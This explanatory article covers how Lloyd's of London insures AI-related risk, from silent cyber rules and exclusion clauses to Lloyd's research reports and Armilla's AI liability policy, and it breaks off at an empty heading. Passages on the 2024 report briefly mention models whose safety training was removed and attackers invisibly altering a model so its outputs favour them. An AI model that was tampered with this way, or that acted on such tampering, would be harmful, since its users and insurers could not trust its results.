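# Lloyd's of London and the insurance of AI risk

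## How Lloyd's works and how AI losses enter its policies

Lloyd's of London is an insurance marketplace, although people often call it an insurer. It grew out of a seventeenth-century coffee house. Separate insurers use it to share risks too large or unusual for one of them to carry alone, including ships, oil platforms and, more recently, computer system failures. A business that buys "a Lloyd's policy" is usually covered by several insurers, each responsible for a fixed share of any loss.

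Losses caused by artificial intelligence can reach those insurers through policies written to cover AI or through ordinary policies written without AI in mind. The ordinary policies probably matter more for now. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, reported that existing products are likely to absorb a few large AI losses first.

### The market and its money

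The capital comes from members: insurance groups, listed companies, partnerships and some individuals. They form syndicates, each of which insures risks under one underwriting team, with each member liable only for its own share. A syndicate is not a legal entity, as Lloyd's explains in *Understanding our marketplace*. It forms for a single calendar year, though most continue from year to year. A company called a managing agent runs the syndicate and employs its underwriters. Two UK regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority, supervise managing agents alongside Lloyd's itself.

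The Corporation of Lloyd's oversees the market and writes no insurance. When underwriters talk about what "Lloyd's requires", they mean the Corporation. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), the insurers' trade association, is a separate body that can draft clauses for its members but cannot make anyone use them. In *How the market works*, Lloyd's reported 52 managing agents, 77 syndicates and 384 brokers at the end of 2022. It also reported 3,464 coverholders, firms that syndicates authorise to sell and issue policies on their behalf.

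Suppose an accountancy firm wants professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a client sues over bad advice, with a limit (the most the policy will pay) of £10 million. *LLM1100*, a page in the Lloyd's manual of HMRC, the UK tax authority, describes the steps. The firm goes to a Lloyd's broker, who discusses premium and terms with an underwriter willing to take a percentage of the risk. The basic terms go on a document called the slip. According to i-law's *Professional Negligence and Liability*, the broker takes the slip to a leading underwriter and then to the "following market", until the subscriptions add up to the whole risk. The lead might take 40 per cent and two followers 30 per cent each. A smaller firm might instead buy from a coverholder, who represents the managing agent, not the customer.

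A client later wins £4 million from the firm. The lead syndicate owes £1.6 million and each follower £1.2 million, and none of them owes more if another cannot pay. What stands behind each share is a sequence of funds that Lloyd's sets out in *Capital structure*, with amounts at the end of 2025:

- Syndicate assets, £95.3 billion. Managing agents hold the premiums in trust and pay claims from them first.
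- Members' funds at Lloyd's, £31.1 billion. Each managing agent works out the capital its syndicate would need to meet its liabilities with 99.5 per cent confidence, and Lloyd's adds 35 per cent. An assessment of £100 million becomes £135 million. One member's deposit cannot pay another member's debts.
- Central assets. The Central Fund holds £3.2 billion, and a further layer that Lloyd's can call up is worth £3.0 billion before deductions. The Corporation's own assets and subordinated debt add about £0.7 billion. The Council of Lloyd's may use this money, at its discretion, for valid claims that a member cannot meet.

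Only the last of these is shared money. If one syndicate badly misjudges its AI exposure and exhausts its members' capital, the others may have to contribute, so the Corporation has a reason to care how individual syndicates word their policies.

The market is large and currently profitable. Lloyd's (2026) reported gross written premium of £34.7 billion for the first half of the year, up 6.9 per cent, and a combined ratio of 90.8 per cent, so claims and expenses took about 91p of each pound of premium earned. Pre-tax profit fell from £4.2 billion to £3.5 billion because investment returns were weaker. Prices also fell by 6.7 per cent across the market, which makes it harder for any one underwriter to insist on tighter wording.

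In November 2026 the Corporation reorganised its supervision. It is moving governance, performance, reserving and syndicate-level capital setting into one function under Rachel Turk, as Kehnscherper reported in *Lloyd's of London Forms New Oversight Arm in Efficiency Push* (2026). The teams that monitor accumulated risks and model capital will report to the chief financial officer, Jim Bichard. The chief executive, Patrick Tiernan, presented the change as a simplification for firms that also answer to other regulators.

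### What a premium has to pay for

An underwriter builds a premium from the expected loss, the expenses of selling and running the policy, and a charge for uncertainty and for the capital that members tie up to back it. If a policy has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a £1 million loss, the expected loss is £10,000 a year. A £2,000 charge for uncertainty and capital brings the total before expenses to £12,000. If expenses are 36 per cent of the premium, roughly the market's ratio in early 2026, that £12,000 is the remaining 64 per cent, and the premium is £18,750.

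If an insurer sells 10,000 such policies and the losses are independent, the total is predictable. The insurer expects 100 claims a year and, at the 99.5 per cent level, should plan for about 126, or £126 million. If every customer instead relies on the same AI model, and that model fails once in a hundred years and causes a claim on every policy, the expected loss per policy is the same. But a year in which the model fails costs £10 billion, and capital set at 99.5 per cent confidence has to cover all of it. This is accumulation, in which one cause produces losses on many policies, and selling more of the same policy increases it.

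### Silent cyber

Silent cover is exposure to a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes. Insurers first faced this problem with computers. A factory's fire policy might not mention malware, but if malware overheats a furnace and the building burns down, the insurer may well have to pay for the loss, even though the premium didn't account for malware. One piece of malicious code could trigger such claims under property, marine and liability policies at the same time.

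In January 2019 the PRA told insurers it expected them to have plans to reduce this unintended exposure. On 4 July, Lloyd's (2019) turned that expectation into a rule with Market Bulletin Y5258, which required every policy either to exclude cyber losses or to cover them in express words ("affirmative cover"). A policy that did neither counted as "non-affirmative", and the managing agent had to fix it. The rule applied from 1 January 2020 to first-party property damage, a group of 19 classes ranging from offshore energy to fine art and livestock. Liability insurance and treaty reinsurance, which covers an insurer's own losses on a whole book of policies, were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021. Policies issued by coverholders did not have to comply until the coverholder's own agreement came up for renewal. Where local law forbade a change of wording, managing agents had to assume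 that the policy covered cyber when they added up their exposure.

The bulletin defined cyber risk broadly, to include both malicious acts such as hacking and non-malicious ones, including "accidental acts or omissions". The definition was not written with chatbots in mind, but an AI system that gives a wrong answer without being attacked fits the non-malicious part fairly well.

Y5258 let underwriters cover anything as long as the wording was clear. Three years later, in August 2022, the Corporation limited that choice for standalone cyber-attack policies through Market Bulletin Y5381. From 31 March 2023, these policies had to exclude losses from state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise, as the law firm Clifford Chance noted in *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). The concern was accumulation, since a state may attack in order to stop another state functioning, which would cause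 losses for a great many policyholders at once.

Underwriters responded with various clauses, which Lloyd's sorted into seven types in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024). The strictest excludes every state-backed attack. Other permitted versions exclude attacks that form part of a war and, outside war, only those that significantly impair a state. Some of these still cover losses elsewhere. Lloyd's banned non-compliant clauses in insurance policies from July 2024. From January 2025 it also banned clauses covering wartime attacks outside the warring states, though a syndicate may still sell that cover through a separate, express grant. Managing agents report twice a year which clauses they have used, so the Corporation can see where the exposure is.

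### Silent AI

Neither Y5258 nor the 2024 bulletin mentions AI. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, uses "silent AI" for AI-related risks that policies neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude, and it finds them in professional indemnity, public liability, cyber and directors' liability insurance. It also reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that many silent AI losses could occur at once because so many businesses depend on a few model providers, a risk insurers also fear from cloud computing. In *How AI is testing insurance cover and claims handling*, Jones (2026), who heads the International Underwriting Association, a London trade body separate from Lloyd's, writes about the gaps AI is exposing in existing cover.

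AI differs from silent cyber because most Lloyd's policies should by now contain some cyber wording, thanks to Y5258, and that wording can apply to AI. In a 2024 review of its model cyber clauses, since updated to November 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association treated AI as a kind of software. Software falls within the term "Computer System", which many of those clauses define to include systems belonging to the insured "or any other party", so a chatbot run by an outside company counts. A clause written for hacking and outages can therefore decide a claim about an AI's bad advice, and the policyholder may not know this.

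Regulation Tomorrow cautions that cyber risk and AI risk are different. The blog is describing what a cyber policy pays for, mostly data breaches and interrupted networks, whereas the association's review concerns what a cyber clause in another type of policy excludes, so the two don't quite contradict each other. A customer could be left uncovered if the professional indemnity insurer refuses the claim because software caused the loss and the cyber insurer refuses it because no system was breached.

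The association rated each model clause for the AI exposure it leaves with the insurer. "Low" means that the clause fully excludes cyber risks. "Medium" means either an exclusion with a write-back, which restores some of the excluded cover, or an express grant of cover with a limitation. "High" means a full grant of cover with no cyber-specific restriction, subject to the rest of the policy. A high rating therefore means more cover for the customer. The ratings are only a guide because members are free to amend the clauses, as the association's *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* page states.

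### One claim, three wordings

In the accountants' example, the firm's AI tool misreads a client's accounts, the firm passes on the resulting tax advice, and the client sues for £4 million. Wrong tax advice is one of the association's own examples, drawn from a survey in which professional advice ranked as the most worrying of four AI scenarios.

If the policy has no cyber or AI wording, the claim probably succeeds. Professional indemnity insurance covers the firm's liability for negligent advice, and how the firm arrived at the advice makes little difference. The association compares relying on AI to relying on junior staff. The syndicates pay £4 million for a risk they may never have asked about. Under Y5258, a Lloyd's policy should now address cyber explicitly, although many policies sold elsewhere may not.

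A full cyber exclusion, rated "low", helps the insurers instead. If the clause removes any loss arising from the use or failure of a Computer System, they can argue that the tool was software, that the loss arose from it, and that they owe nothing. The accounting firm can reply that its own failure to check the output was a human mistake, and that the tool had not failed in the usual sense, since it ran normally but produced a wrong figure. The outcome depends on the clause's causal wording, with "directly caused by" better for the firm than "arising out of".

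The hard case is a policy with a write-back, which restores some of the cover that an exclusion removes. If a policy excludes cyber losses but restores up to £1 million of cover for negligent professional services performed with a computer, the insurers pay £1 million of a £4 million loss and the firm pays the rest. If the write-back restores cover only for physical damage, such as a fire that follows a computer fault, it would not cover a tax adviser's negligent advice. Both clauses could carry a "medium" rating, so a buyer can learn little from the rating about how much of a particular claim the insurers would pay.

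### Exclusions aimed at AI

Since January 2026, American insurers have had a less selective way to exclude AI losses. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the US market uses, introduced optional endorsements (amendments attached to a policy) that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability insurance. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury. These endorsements would not determine whether the accountants' claim is covered, because general liability insurance does not normally cover professional advice.

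The London market has followed unevenly. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a law firm's presentation to the association's wordings forum in April, included a lawyer's specimen of an "absolute" exclusion, which is not an association clause. It applies to any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". It also applies to an insured's failure to spot AI-made content from someone else, so an accountant fooled by an AI-forged invoice could lose cover without having used an AI tool. Hopkins also offered underwriters a gentler option, a set of questions for the application form, such as who checks the output and what their qualifications are.

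Regulation Tomorrow reports that some insurers are adding AI exclusions and lower limits to cyber, professional indemnity and directors' policies. Others are clarifying what they cover. Beazley, a large insurer at Lloyd's, launched a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks for its cyber product, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). A few syndicates back policies that explicitly cover AI losses.

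### Should Lloyd's dictate the wording?

The first argument for a mandate is that an underwriter who alone raises AI at renewal, while prices are falling, gives the broker a reason to try a competitor. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. It would also let the Corporation count AI exposure across syndicates, as it now does for state-backed attacks, and the Corporation has something of a duty to do so as long as the Central Fund backs every syndicate. Customers would also find out what their policies cover before a loss instead of in court.

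One objection is that there is no agreed definition of AI. Hopkins collected definitions from a range of bodies, and they differ widely. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's is "a technology that is autonomous". The association's own, automated software that generates outputs from a statistical model, seems to include an old-fashioned credit score. Underwriters also have very little claims data, and if Lloyd's forces them to choose between covering a risk they can't measure and excluding it, many will exclude it. The rule on state-backed attacks also drew complaints. Clifford Chance observed that it could make Lloyd's policies inconsistent with those sold elsewhere, though the large reinsurer Munich Re supported it. Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022) reported a concern that the rule would cause disputes, because it is difficult to prove that a state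 backed an attack.

Turk appears to lean towards leaving wording to the market. Her remarks in Lloyd's *Q2 Market Message 2026*, a briefing on 14 May, concerned cyber policies, in particular whether underwriters mean to cover liability under them. Wells (2026), in *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*, reports that she acknowledged Lloyd's mixed history of dictating wordings and urged the market to regulate itself through consistency and transparency. She told Insurance Times that Lloyd's was "not seeking to become prescriptive" and would rely on the association's expertise, adding that "shining a light on the issue" tends to produce action. That may be so, although a mandate forced underwriters to make the choice on silent cyber.

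Most of the objections apply more strongly to a rule like Y5381, which dictates whether a loss is covered, than to one like Y5258, which only requires the policy to say whether it is. The difficulty of defining AI affects both. A narrower rule could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring every cyber exclusion to state whether it applies when software is working normally but gets something wrong. That would resolve the accountants' claim without defining AI, though it wouldn't affect policies that have no cyber exclusion.

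## What Lloyd's research says about AI and catastrophic cyber loss

Underwriters have little claims history on rare cyber events, so they rely partly on research, some of which the Corporation publishes itself. For several years it did so through Futureset, a programme of reports, events and scenario models about risks that hit many countries or industries at once. Lloyd's launched it after the pandemic exposed gaps in insurers' understanding of such risks, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's looks to tackle systemic and black swan risks*. The name now seems to have fallen out of use. By October 2026, Futureset's old web address showed a general page of news and risk reports that didn't mention the name, though Lloyd's doesn't appear to have announced a closure.

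### The 2019 report

The Corporation's first long study of AI, *Taking control* (2019), was written with the University of Surrey and predates Futureset. It was mostly about machines that make mistakes nobody can explain. It listed five risks: general uncertainty about a new technology, prejudice learned from old data, opaque decisions, unclear legal liability and weak security. Liability was unclear because a manufacturer normally answers for a defect in its design, whereas an AI system's harmful decision may come from how it interpreted a situation its designers never considered.

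Lloyd's expected AI to affect product liability and recall, motor liability, professional indemnity, medical malpractice, cyber, fidelity insurance (which covers fraud by employees) and political risk. A hospital that used AI only to suggest referrals could still be liable if those referrals led to needless invasive procedures. The owner of a hijacked chatbot might have to pay for the attack it launched, unless they could show that they had taken reasonable security measures. Lloyd's also expected phishing by chatbot and fraud using faked audio and video.

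It also described a business opportunity. Insurers that moved early would learn enough about AI to advise customers on good practice, and so would shape how the technology developed. This is an early version of the claim that insurance can make AI safer, although the advice was meant for businesses buying insurance, not specifically for developers of the most capable models.

### The 2024 report

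Five years later, Lloyd's attention had shifted to attackers. *Generative AI* (March 2024) gave three reasons why language models had so far made little difference to cybercrime. Developers kept their models' weights secret, and nobody can run a model without its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Large models were also expensive. Training Meta's Llama 2 cost about $10 million in electricity and hardware use. Finally, developers added guard-rails by training models to refuse harmful requests, screening what users typed and cutting off those who asked for dangerous things.

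The secrecy and the guard-rails work only while the developer controls the model. In early 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked, and in July Meta released Llama 2 openly. Other people soon published versions with the safety training removed. The cost barrier was also falling. By September 2023 a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could run on a MacBook with no internet connection. Lloyd's concluded that no central safeguard would meaningfully restrain criminals who used such models.

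The report left out autonomous and highly capable AI systems because Lloyd's found no "quantitative or even qualitative information" on the risk. What remains is an account of people using AI to attack other people, organised around four drivers of cyber threat. Lloyd's rated each for the strength of the evidence and the potential impact:

| Driver | Evidence | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | High | Very high |
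| Campaign planning and execution | High | High |
| Risk-reward analysis | Low | Low/medium |
| Single points of failure (summary table) | Low | Medium/high |
| Single points of failure (detailed box) | Medium | Very high |

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. Lloyd's thought that language models could cut the cost of finding one by orders of magnitude, even in firmware and device drivers, where human experts struggle. It expected attackers to gain more from these tools than defenders, because criminals have a direct financial incentive and can specialise in obscure targets, while companies run old software that they may be unable to patch.

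Campaign planning means choosing victims and preparing material to deceive them, which used to need a lot of human attention. Risk-reward analysis concerns whether AI helps criminals hide their identity and move the money, and Lloyd's found little evidence that it does.

The two ratings for single points of failure differ, and Lloyd's didn't explain why. The higher one fits the report's text better, since the report describes a market already concentrated in a few AI providers and flaws that could spread through shared training data. The difference matters because single points of failure are the driver most directly linked to catastrophe. An attack on a shared provider can reach thousands of policyholders, whereas easier discovery of flaws and better phishing mostly lead to more attacks.

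Lloyd's then separated "manageable" cyber catastrophes from state-backed attacks. Most criminals want to stay unnoticed, so they keep their attacks contained, and a manageable catastrophe usually happens when that containment fails. AI would raise the risk by letting criminals target more businesses, but lower it by helping them design better controls. After accounting for the new dependence on AI providers, Lloyd's expected a moderate increase in these catastrophes and a faster rise in smaller losses. The argument about containment doesn't apply to states, which may want indiscriminate damage. Lloyd's expected their cyber weapons to improve but could not tell whether governments would use them more. The report had set aside the case of an AI system acting without instructions, which the containment argument also doesn't cover, because such a system may have no reason to keep an attack small.

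### How the forecasts have held up

Lloyd's expected smaller cyber losses to grow in number, size and variety for 12 to 24 months, then level off as defences caught up. It repeated the forecast when it announced the report in *Generative AI is reshaping the cyber threat landscape* (2024). By that forecast, losses should have begun to level off between March 2025 and March 2026.

Attackers seem to be getting faster. CyberCube, which models cyber catastrophes for insurers, says in *AI Catastrophe Risk* that the time attackers need to exploit a flaw is falling from months to hours. This alone doesn't show that losses are growing, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws.

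Whether an exploited flaw causes an insured loss, and how large a loss, depends on how many companies criminals use it against and whether the victims have good backups or insurance. The Lloyd's Market Association reported in its *CEO Update, Q3 2026* that routine claims took 51.1 per cent of premium in the first half of 2026, up from 48.3 per cent a year earlier, while major claims fell from 10.4 to 6.8 per cent. These figures don't isolate cyber losses because they combine every class of insurance. The 6.7 per cent fall in prices would also by itself lift the routine claims figure from 48.3 to about 51.8 per cent if claims stayed the same.

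Cyber premiums are also falling, which is mild evidence against a surge in insured cyber losses. Insurers facing a surge would normally charge more, although competition can hold prices down for a while. The predicted plateau in losses remains possible.

The forecast about catastrophes has held up less well. Lloyd's called a sharp rise in risk very unlikely without "massive improvements in AI effectiveness", and thought industry oversight and governance made those improvements improbable. That reasoning was odd, because Lloyd's had described a few pages earlier how Meta's releases had defeated that governance. Controls on who may use a model also do little to stop developers from building a better one. The improvements came anyway, and today's leading models are far more capable than those of early 2024.

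In May 2026, Rachel Turk described cyber as a market without historical catastrophe losses to learn from, Wells reported. So the forecast hasn't failed, but the main reason for calling a sharp rise very unlikely no longer holds.

### The payments attack

In October 2023, Lloyd's published an estimate of the economic loss from a hypothetical cyber attack that disrupts a major financial payments system and harms businesses around the world (Lloyd's, 2023). The scenario is one of nine that Lloyd's built with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model systemic risks, which are events that harm many countries or industries at once. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* adds that the attackers strike several financial organisations simultaneously. The headline estimate is that global output over the following five years would be $3.5 trillion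 lower than without the attack, including losses of $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan.

That headline is an average of three versions of the event, weighted by how likely each is. Lloyd's published the loss for the mildest and the worst versions, and its other figures imply roughly $9 trillion for the middle one. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss:

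| Severity | Lost GDP over five years | Probability | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | $73 billion |
| Severe | about $9 trillion | 0.50% | about $46 billion |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | $19 billion |
| Any of the three | $3.5 trillion on average | 3.94% | about $138 billion |

Lloyd's rounds the total to $140 billion. The "1 in 30" chance that Lloyd's quotes is for the mildest version only, and the chance of any version is about 1 in 25. Dividing $3.5 trillion by 30 therefore gives too low a figure, about $117 billion.

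It isn't clear whether those probabilities are annual or cover five years. Lloyd's describes them as the probability of the event within five years, but labels them "1 in 30-year" and so on, which is how insurers usually write annual probabilities. Its methodology page also defines probability over five years, but gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. If the probabilities are annual, the expected loss is about $140 billion a year, some 15 times the just over $9 billion in cyber premiums paid worldwide in 2022. If they cover five years, it is about $28 billion a year, or three times those premiums.

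Lost GDP is very different from insured loss, so neither ratio shows that cyber insurance was underpriced. Suppose a shop can't take card payments for ten days and its contribution to GDP falls by $500,000. If it has no cyber policy, the insured loss is zero. A policy with a $200,000 limit would pay at most that, and might pay nothing if it covers failures of the shop's own computers but not of the payments network, or if it excludes state-backed attacks. The GDP figure also includes years of weaker growth, which no cyber policy insures. Conversely, insurers pay for investigators, lawyers and data recovery, spending that doesn't reduce GDP. The scenario shows how much of a disaster would fall on uninsured businesses and governments, but an underwriter can't derive a premium from it.

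Some of this applies to a failure at a shared AI provider. A large provider's customers could all lose service on the same day even if no attacker touched their own systems, which is the same accumulation problem. As with payments, the damage would depend on how long recovery took and whether customers had another way to work.

The dollar figures don't carry over to the failure of an AI provider, and neither do the probabilities, which are for a deliberate attack on finance. Many businesses could switch to another AI model or go back to doing the work by hand, whereas it is harder to work around a payments network that is down. An AI provider can also keep running while giving wrong answers, which a payments network rarely does. In the 2024 report, Lloyd's described attackers causing this by invisibly altering a model so that its results favoured them. It also noted that insurers who used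 similar models to choose their risks might all make the same misjudgement without knowing it.

Wrong answers from a language model may be harder to undo than an outage, because a company can't take back six months of bad advice as easily as it can restore files from a backup. Actuarial Review cites the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's view that people can usually reverse the effects of a cyber event, which limits the largest possible loss. It suggests that language models may weaken that limit.

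### What underwriters think

The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members about AI in 2025 because there was almost no claims data. It wrote 65 loss scenarios across ten classes of insurance and received 144 responses, 94 per cent of them from underwriters. Only four scenarios drew enough answers to report. The association scored each out of five for viability (whether the loss could happen now) and for magnitude (how much of a typical policy limit it might use), then multiplied the two. It gives the number of answers only as a range, from six to 19, so the numbers in the last column are estimates based on the published percentages.

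| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Overall impact (out of 25) | Likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong professional advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72, moderate | 19 |
| System downtime from an AI malfunction | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82, moderate | 8 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19, low | 11 |
| Recall of a product designed or made by AI | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57, minimal | 6 |

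The association also prints the advice score as 10.37, apparently because it gives that scenario's viability as 2.73 in one place. The rating is "moderate" either way. With samples this small, the gap between advice and downtime means little. If eight people answered on downtime, one different answer would shift a result by 12.5 percentage points.

Respondents were fairly relaxed about customers' risk management, rating it adequate to some degree in 82 per cent of answers across all the scenarios. The basis for this confidence is unclear, since many respondents found the questions difficult and insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI at all. Respondents were less relaxed about the size of a claim for bad advice, which 58 per cent thought might reach the full policy limit. In 86 per cent of all answers, they expected customers to use AI more widely within two or three years.

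The survey asked about one loss at a time, so a moderate rating for AI downtime describes a single customer's claim. It doesn't measure the combined loss if the same fault stops a thousand customers on one day. The association told respondents to assume that the policy covered the loss, so the scores don't reflect exclusions. Its later work has followed up on the scenario that worried respondents most. By October 2026, its wordings committee had written a model definition of AI systems, and a project to draft AI clauses for professional indemnity policies was about to start.

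### Cyber pricing and the disaster scenarios in 2026

In May 2026 the Corporation rated the adequacy of cyber prices as "Marginal" and their direction as "Rapid Weakening". Turk had already told the market in *2025 Q4 Market Messages* (2025) that its ambitions to grow in cyber were worrying. According to Wells, Turk said that prices were under pressure even before anyone considered AI, and that underwriters had no past catastrophes to learn from and so could reasonably disagree about how bad one would be. She urged caution. An underwriter who assumes a mild catastrophe can charge less and win the business, and may look right for years.

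The Corporation limits that temptation with its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, which are separate from the Cambridge models. Every syndicate must estimate its losses from a set of compulsory events, including hurricanes, earthquakes and cyber attacks. Under guidelines in *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), a syndicate's estimated loss from an event should not exceed 80 per cent of the sum of its capital assessment and expected profit before reinsurance, or 30 per cent after it. If that sum is £110 million, the limits are £88 million and £33 million. The choice of scenarios matters because a syndicate can stay within the limits for every listed event and still be badly exposed to an unlisted one.

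Lloyd's is replacing some of its cyber scenarios. Business Wire described an earlier set consisting of a cloud outage, a power or infrastructure outage and a major malware attack. In *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*, Lloyd's said that it had been developing four new cyber scenarios since late 2025, partly because the market had questioned the relevance of the existing ones. Syndicates were to test the new set twice during 2026 while still reporting on the old. But in May, Turk told Insurance Times that one scenario was being replaced, probably by the fourth quarter. In July guidance, Lloyd's asked syndicates to include four cyber scenarios in their 2027 plans but did not specify whether these were the new ones. Lloyd's has not said in any of these documents whether any of the new scenarios involves an AI provider.

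A syndicate worried about AI can report it another way. Every syndicate must define two further events that represent its largest accumulations outside the standard list, and from the 2027 plans onward it must also name and describe them on a separate form. The loss ceilings don't apply to these events for syndicates that use their own capital models, but the Corporation will at least be able to count how many syndicates chose an AI failure.

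## AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's syndicates

Some Lloyd's syndicates now explicitly cover AI errors, though they have almost no past claims on which to base prices. Two start-ups, Armilla of Toronto and Testudo, sell the best-documented of these policies. They design the cover, choose the customers and quote the prices, but neither has the capital of an insurer. The syndicates behind Testudo's policy take on its risk, although American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* reports that Lloyd's takes it on its own balance sheet.

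### How a start-up comes to sell Lloyd's cover

Both companies went through the Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week accelerator. Start-ups there pitch to investors and market experts (Ross, 2026). Armilla took part in 2023. According to *Armilla AI*, a Lloyd's page about the Lab's alumni, the company designed a warranty and a liability policy there and persuaded syndicates to provide capacity, the amount of risk they agree to carry.

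A start-up must become a coverholder before it can issue policies on behalf of Lloyd's syndicates. The start-up Armilla became one in 2024, after Chaucer, an insurance group at Lloyd's, sponsored its application. A contract called a binder sets out what a coverholder may sell, to whom and up to what limit. Chaucer leads Armilla's binder, and two more insurers, Axis Capital and Convex, have since added their backing. Coverholders usually earn commission on premiums, so they can profit from business that loses the syndicates money, and the binder is the syndicates' main protection against this.

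### The warranty that came first

Armilla's earlier product was a warranty for companies that buy AI software. If the software misses performance levels that Armilla has measured beforehand, the buyer can recover up to a year's cost of the software without suing. *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), from the US broker One80 Intermediaries, puts the premium at 3 to 5 per cent of the software subscription, plus $10,000 to $20,000 to assess the model. A company paying $200,000 a year for software would pay a premium of $6,000 to $10,000 for up to $200,000 of cover. The assessment could cost more than the insurance, though one assessment serves every customer of the same model. Ignoring expenses, the insurers would break even at those premiums if between one in 33 and one in 20 warranties paid out in full each year.

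One80 Intermediaries' *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a limit of $1 million per contract and $3 million for any one model, however many clients use it. The $3 million cap controls accumulation. The warranty excludes cyber-attacks, outages, changes the vendor makes to the model after testing, and data that are faulty or incomplete compared with the data Armilla tested. The data exclusion could matter a good deal, because models often perform worse when incoming data stop resembling their training data. To claim, a buyer must first give the vendor time to fix the problem, then supply the data needed to reproduce it.

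### The liability policy of April 2025

The liability policy pays when somebody else claims against the customer. Companies that sell AI systems and companies that only use them can both apply. Chaucer (2025) offered it to American businesses, for claims arising anywhere in the world. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Armilla also planned to launch in the UK and the European Union, but Armilla's product page still mentions brokers only in the United States and Canada, so the British accountants whose AI tool misread a client's accounts could probably not buy the policy.

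Before offering cover, Armilla assesses from outside how reliable the AI system is and how the customer governs it. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, described the aim as getting comfortable with a model's "probability of degradation". Chaucer's Tom Graham said his group would refuse systems it thought too prone to breakdown. Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) advertises cover that a customer can secure in 24 hours. That seems fast for a technical review, unless the 24 hours start after the review is finished.

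Sources differ on what triggers payment. Armilla (2025) announced a "broadly affirmative trigger" for AI that fails to perform as intended, including hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and other errors that lead to damages. Under that description, one harmful wrong answer would probably be enough. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times article, describes a narrower trigger, under which a mistake alone is not enough and the insurer must judge that the AI has performed worse than initially expected. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* gives a stricter condition, performance "significantly below expectations".

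Armilla's later descriptions leave it unclear whether an AI system must underperform for the policy to pay. Armilla (2026) called the policy "all risks" and listed hallucination, inaccuracies and drift (performance that worsens over time) alongside "measurable underperformance", which suggests that any of them could trigger cover. But Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* ties nearly every type of cover to an underperforming system. The closest thing to policy wording is an example in Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, where a firm's purchasing agent is "scheduled with an order-accuracy Model Metric", falls below it and orders from the wrong suppliers. The capital letters suggest a term that the policy defines, and "scheduled" suggests that the policy lists a minimum score for that system. In another example on the same page, the insurance pays after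 a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy the retailer doesn't offer, and Armilla mentions no metric.

Armilla doesn't appear to have published the full policy wording, and it warns on its website that descriptions there do not change the contract, so the trigger remains unclear. Some systems may have a minimum score while others don't, in which case the trigger varies from customer to customer.

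### From 95 to 85 per cent

The company gives the example of a chatbot that provides correct information 95 per cent of the time at first and 85 per cent later. For every 100,000 answers, errors rise from 5,000 to 15,000. The policy doesn't pay for the errors themselves, so the insurers owe nothing if nobody makes a claim.

If one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a $20,000 claim, an increase from 5,000 to 15,000 errors raises the number of claims from five to 15 and their total cost from $100,000 to $300,000. If the policy pays only when accuracy falls, the company bears the $100,000 itself in a normal year, because Armilla expected those 5,000 errors. After a fall in accuracy, it isn't clear whether the insurers would owe the full $300,000 or only the extra $200,000. The chatbot would have made about a third of the mistakes anyway, and nobody can identify which ones.

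Showing that accuracy has fallen is easier, at least when the fall is this large. In a random sample of 200 answers, a chatbot that is 95 per cent accurate gets about ten wrong and one that is 85 per cent accurate gets about 30 wrong, a difference too large to blame on chance. A fall to 94 per cent would mean about 12 errors, which couldn't be distinguished from chance variation in a sample of that size.

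### Air Canada's chatbot

A chatbot can make a small but expensive mistake even when its overall performance isn't declining. A man who bought an Air Canada ticket to attend his grandmother's funeral asked the airline's chatbot about its bereavement discount. The chatbot told him that he could apply up to 90 days after the flight, but the airline required passengers to apply before buying. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal awarded him damages and interest. According to GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

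Armilla told the Financial Times that its policy would have covered this loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. One wrong answer is weak evidence that it did. If one question in 1,000 concerns bereavement fares, a chatbot that would otherwise be 95 per cent accurate could get all of those questions wrong and still be at least 94.9 per cent accurate. Scoring each topic separately would reveal the fault, but only if someone had thought to test bereavement fares in advance.

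Even under the broad trigger, a single passenger's discount would probably fall below the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. The airline would also have to pay to repair the chatbot, since the policy covers only claims by others. For the same reason, the policy would not cover embarrassment. The courier company DPD had a public relations problem when it disabled part of a chatbot that had sworn at customers, but the press reported no lawsuit that an insurer could have covered.

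### What the policy pays, and up to what limit

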